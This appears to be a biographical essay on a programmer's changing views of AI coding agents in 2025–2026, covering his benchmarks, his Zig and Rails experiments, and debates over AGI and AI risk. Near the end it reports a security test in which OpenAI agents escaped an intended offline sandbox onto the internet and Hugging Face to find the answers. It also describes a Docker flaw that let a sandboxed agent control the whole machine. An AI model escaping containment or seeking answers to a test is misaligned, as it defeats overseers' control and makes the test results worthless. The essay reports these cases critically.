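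He had also called AI "a glorified text generator", and many listeners took that as contempt. Akita says he meant it literally. Autocorrect generates text too, and people find it useful without thinking it intelligent. "Glorified" referred to the people who glorified AI, whom he compared to the apes around the monolith in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Akita blames short clips for his reputation as an opponent of AI. His full explanation took about four hours each time, and a clip might include the insult without the rest. He says that on every podcast after the first he told listeners that he liked these tools. In Episode 135, from January 2023, he was already recommending ChatGPT for routine programming, which supports his main point. But he chose the phrases that spread so widely, and someone who had only heard him call AI a glorified text generator and a bubble had reason to think he was against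 it.

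## From testing coding models to relying on them, 2025 to 2026

In the spring of 2025 Akita gave his opinion of AI on his blog at much greater length than in the podcast clips, and he was hardly less critical. He had written a small chat program in Python, with five files of up to about 400 lines each, and left the code messy on purpose. He then asked several models in turn to tidy the code and write tests for it. He ran some models on his own graphics card and used others, such as Claude and Gemini, online. He used Aider for this, a free tool that sends a model the relevant files and saves its changes.

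Akita repeated the experiment with the same prompts. On the first run Gemini 2.5 did what he asked. On the second it broke the main program and never produced a working test. On the third it improved the code a little and finished the test after several corrections. The other models' results varied as much, so he could not name a winner.

On 1 May 2025 he said that "Pure Vibe Coding, with zero interaction from a programmer, does not work." In vibe coding, a person tells a model what they want and lets it write the code. He also guessed that language models were near the top of an S-curve, where progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. His example was image recognition, which improved steeply from 2012 and only marginally after 2018.

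### A program in Zig

Akita suspected that models mostly reproduce code that appeared often in their training data, and so would fail at anything new. *When Do LLMs Fail at Programming?* (Akita, 2025) describes how he tested this with Zig, a young language whose rules still change between versions. He asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a chat program that would load a model through llama.cpp, a C++ library. Gemini kept writing outdated Zig. After four or five hours and more than $50, the program compiled and opened a chat but never showed the loaded model's reply.

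He then tried to teach a model the language. In *Teaching the Latest Zig to Your LLM*, Akita (2025) argued that it would be wasteful to send the model 50,000 tokens of documentation each time he wanted to fix a 50-line file. He instead used LoRA, a method that keeps a model's existing weights fixed and trains a much smaller set to add to them. After more than an hour of training on his 24-gigabyte card, the model would respond yes when asked if it knew Zig 0.14, but its answers were poor. In *Final Attempt to Train an LLM with LoRA*, Akita (2025) described renting a larger machine and retraining a model four times the size, but this second attempt also failed.

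Between the Zig program and the retraining, Akita compared language models to loot boxes, which are paid random prizes in video games, usually of little value. He had spent nearly $150 in under a week on about a hundred attempts. About half tidied the code reasonably well, and fewer produced tests that passed. He pointed out that the companies charge by the token, so they earn money from the failures too. He found AI useful for research, but said a model can never be right every time because it draws its tokens at random.

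That is true, but it matters less if something can catch the errors. Suppose a model succeeds in half its attempts and a reliable test rejects the failures. The chance of at least one success is then 87.5% in three independent attempts (1 − 0.5³) and 99.9% in ten. Akita did not get this benefit in 2025 because the models could not write reliable tests and his attempts were not independent. Each failure stayed in the context, and the model tended to repeat it.

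### The argument against AGI

In June, Akita (2025) discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI or Skynet Isn't Coming Anytime Soon*, using the term for a system that reasons, decides and improves on its own as a human does. He argued that a language model can only return information from its training, or random combinations of it. To be able to solve any problem, it would need a causal model of every problem, which amounts to having all the answers beforehand. He concluded that a language model cannot supply a solution nobody has found, including whatever discovery would make AGI possible. That discovery, he wrote, might be two years away or twenty.

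Akita called this a certainty and said that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had proved it mathematically, but he referred readers to a video and named no theorem. Requiring a causal model of every problem would also rule out human intelligence, since no human has one. And combining old material can produce something new, because a new proof or program usually consists of familiar steps in an unfamiliar order. Akita made a stronger case that company heads who announce that AGI is close, and who have products to sell, bear the burden of proving it.

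### Coding agents in daily use

In January 2026 Akita returned to the abandoned Zig program, as he described in *AI Agents* (Akita, 2026). Zig and llama.cpp had both changed, so he wrote one deliberately bad prompt asking for the old code to be updated, made to work and split into smaller files. He used Crush, a harness, which is ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop to work in. When the model calls the compiler, the harness runs it and adds the error messages to the context, and the model responds with a change to the code. This turns a language model into a coding agent, which can edit files, run programs and correct its own work.

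| Model | Date | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | Over $50 | Opened a chat but showed no reply |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | About $8 | Worked after two prompts |
| GPT 5.1 Codex | January 2026 | About $6 | Worked after a few more prompts |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | Almost $14 | Worked, after first stopping with a broken build |
| MiniMax v2.1 | January 2026 | Not given | Compiled but crashed |

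None of the open models, which anyone can download, produced a working program. Akita warned readers not to generalise from one small task. He also remembered the 2025 version as never having compiled, but his post from the time contradicts this.

By February he was building whole applications this way. The largest was The M.Akita Chronicles, a newsletter with a blog and a podcast, which he managed through a bot on the chat service Discord instead of the usual administration pages. Akita counted 274 commits, or saved sets of changes, in eight days. He worked along the lines of Extreme Programming, in which programmers work in short cycles, often in pairs, with constant testing and review. He used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in place of the second programmer.

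After release, Akita made 125 more commits in ten days to four projects already in use, and concluded that nobody finishes software with a single prompt. He also spent days on a failed system for finding speech bubbles in manga pages, then threw it out and rebuilt it in hours around a model someone else had already trained. In May, after more than 500 hours and 24 repositories, he judged that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were good enough for daily programming, but that without review and Extreme Programming the extra output turned into slop.

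### Whether the old explanations still hold

In "RANT: Did Akita Bend Over for AI??", from 24 February 2026, Akita wrote that everything in his last videos and podcasts still held. He acknowledged, however, that models now got things right more often than wrong and that he no longer had to check every step.

Akita is right that the mechanism has not changed, and his sentence about pure vibe coding still holds because he directed the work throughout. But in May 2025 he had called the models "PRETTY useless for real programming" and predicted that an agent told to fix every bug in a directory would certainly leave it worse. Nine months later he was releasing applications built with an agent. He had also attributed the errors of 2025 to the design of the models and the top of the S-curve, rather than to a passing weakness. The error rate then fell sharply while the basic design stayed the same,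 which counted against his explanation as well as his forecast.

Akita's view of how AI would affect programming jobs changed less. In 2025 he expected one good programmer with AI tools to replace a building full of people, and those who only copy and paste to lose their jobs first. In January he added that agents could do the tedious work that senior programmers used to give to juniors. He also said that attending a good college was "no longer optional", though in 2009 he had written that disciplined people could learn on their own.

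By February Akita was saying that AI would replace only bad programmers, a claim that his own picture of the emptied building makes doubtful. If one person can do the work of many, employers will need fewer good programmers too, unless demand for software grows as fast. The experienced people who catch an agent's mistakes were once juniors, and Akita learned much of what he knows from the sort of routine jobs he now gives to Claude.

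He still called AI a bubble and expected it to end like the dot-com boom, with the technology outlasting the companies that had counted on easy money. The comparison explains how he can use AI every day and still expect many AI companies to fail. It is less useful as a forecast because it includes no date.

### The Rails benchmark

In April 2026 Akita began testing models on a standard task. Each had to build a chat application in Rails 8 by itself, using RubyLLM, a Ruby library for communicating with language models. The first round covered 33 models, and Akita later revised its rankings. After a second audit, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 shared the lead with 97 points out of 100. Models commonly lost points by calling functions that did not exist, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in July, when it scored 58.

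The scores were fairly rough. GPT 5.6 Sol scored 92 in July, then 85 when Akita audited the same work again. He told readers to treat all models scoring above 90 as one group, and a growing number of models were reaching it.

In September Akita released version 4 of his benchmark, after discarding an intermediate version. Models now work on a Rails application in which he has planted real security flaws from the public CVE catalogue. He tested 39 models over nine days, at a cost of more than $4,000, and ranked them by vigilance rather than by how much of the work they completed. A program can do everything the client asked and still let an attacker in. One large open model, for instance, let an administrator back door through.

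Scores from different versions of Akita's benchmark cannot be compared. Opus 4.7 scored 97 in the spring for building a chat application, while Muse Wonder scored 97 in October for vigilance in a sabotaged one. Muse Wonder worked for only two hours, but quotas and hangs stretched the run to nearly 15 days.

### The convergence thesis

In October 2026 Akita drew conclusions from these tests in "LLMs + Agents = competent enough". He argued that language models had converged and that their basic design, the transformer, was near its limit. He attributed the leap that programmers felt in 2025 and 2026 to the harness, and named tool calling, long working sessions, and prompt caching, which saves the calculations for text the model has already processed so that each round of the loop costs less. In August, though, he had dismissed "harness engineering" as jargon used to sell courses, much as he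 had once dismissed service-oriented architecture.

His best evidence comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 69 on the Rails task in the harness opencode and 89 when Akita ran it in Claude Code's loop. That difference is too large to be explained by imprecise marking. But Opus 4.7 scored 97 in opencode, 28 points more than DeepSeek did there, so the choice of model mattered at least as much. In August, newly trained versions of two DeepSeek models gained nine or ten points each.

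The history also fits the thesis poorly. In May 2025 Akita was running the models' code and handing back the error messages, which is the basic loop of a coding agent, but the models kept repeating themselves without making progress. Better harnesses helped later, but the models also got better at using them. In The Dynamic Rubyist's *My Robot Year*, another Ruby programmer dates the tipping point to the autumn of 2025 and credits the models.

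A broader measure also provides evidence against a ceiling on model performance. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, it reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. The index does not measure how much of the gain came from harnesses, and one record does not establish a new trend, but the result does not suggest that progress is levelling off. A week later Epoch AI found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable, which fits part of Akita's thesis, though rival models can stay close to one another while all of them keep improving.

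### A new proof

In June 2025 Akita also made a stronger claim, that a language model cannot produce a solution nobody has found. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, put that claim to the test in September 2026. Whether a smooth flow can develop an infinite speed is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof.

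Akita (2026) replied the next day that OpenAI had won by brute force and had avoided the real problem, which has no outside force. The official statement of the problem does allow one. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, using AI heavily, also proved the version without an outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

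"Brute force" is only partly accurate. The agents produced some 130 billion tokens, but a blind search would need far more, because a proof with just three options at each of 100 steps has 3¹⁰⁰ possible routes, a 48-digit number. The models must have been good at choosing which routes to try.

Credit for the method is disputed. Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if Buckmaster is right and the agents began from a human idea, they completed a proof that had not existed, which is enough to refute the claim of June 2025. The system is still not an AGI in Akita's sense, because people chose the problem and organised the search. The use of a harness to run thousands of agents together is also compatible with his thesis about harnesses.

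Later in September Akita published a post titled "The Limits of LLMs: Good at Reproducing What Exists. Expensive for What Doesn't". His own work supports the claim that new things are expensive for LLMs, which is much easier to defend than the claim that they are impossible. Since May he had been trying to convert games for Nintendo's NES console to run on Sega's Master System. Super Mario Bros. ran so slowly that he had to speed up the simulated console fivefold. He got stuck and stopped in August. Then another developer published a fast version, rewritten by hand, and Akita had Claude Fable and GPT Astra study it. That code, and a program that checked each translated routine against the original, helped him finally get his conversion running properly.

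### AI risk and a locked-down agent

Akita's reply to OpenAI was part of a long attack on that week's AI news. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had said AGI had arrived, and Akita pointed out that Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on. He argued that talk of catastrophe helps AI companies too, because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares.

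He was harshest about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety (2026) reported in *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. Akita's criticisms don't bear on whether the warning is correct. He called the resignation virtue signalling, questioned whether Coxon had really given up any shares, and passed on a theory that the affair was a coordinated campaign, while admitting he had no proof.

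Akita argues that software can do harm only through equipment people have connected to it, and that people can disconnect it. He applied this argument to a security test in which OpenAI's agents broke out onto the internet and into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for the answers. He blamed ordinary bugs and careless permissions. But OpenAI's engineers had meant to keep the agents offline, and the agents found a flaw in the barrier, so disconnecting software is a safeguard only if somebody notices the problem in time.

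Akita is more cautious in his own work than his rhetoric suggests. In March he released ai-jail, which runs a coding agent inside a sandbox that limits what it can reach on the computer. The first versions had a serious hole because they gave the agent access to Docker, a program for running other software in containers, and through Docker it could take control of the whole machine. In July, after a bug report proved this, Akita switched that access off by default. By then he had spent five months letting agents run commands without asking him, and although none had deleted his files, he still did not trust them. He also keeps snapshots of his disks and separate backups.

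### *Competent Enough*

In October 2026 Akita published a free book, *Competent Enough*, based on his blog's 131 posts from that year. It runs to almost half a million words in 20 chapters and 10 appendices. AI agents drafted the chapters in parallel, following written rules. Akita required every paragraph to have a hidden marker linking it to the original post, and a program rejected chapters that contained errors. The fact-checking also found mistakes in his posts. He calls the book a preview and asks readers to report more mistakes.

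Later that month he trained a small language model from scratch on a single graphics card as a study project. It wrote 58 of 100 simple Python functions correctly and scored zero on every task that required it to work in a repository. He then published more benchmark results, followed by a post about getting the 1998 racing game Colin McRae Rally to run in 4K.
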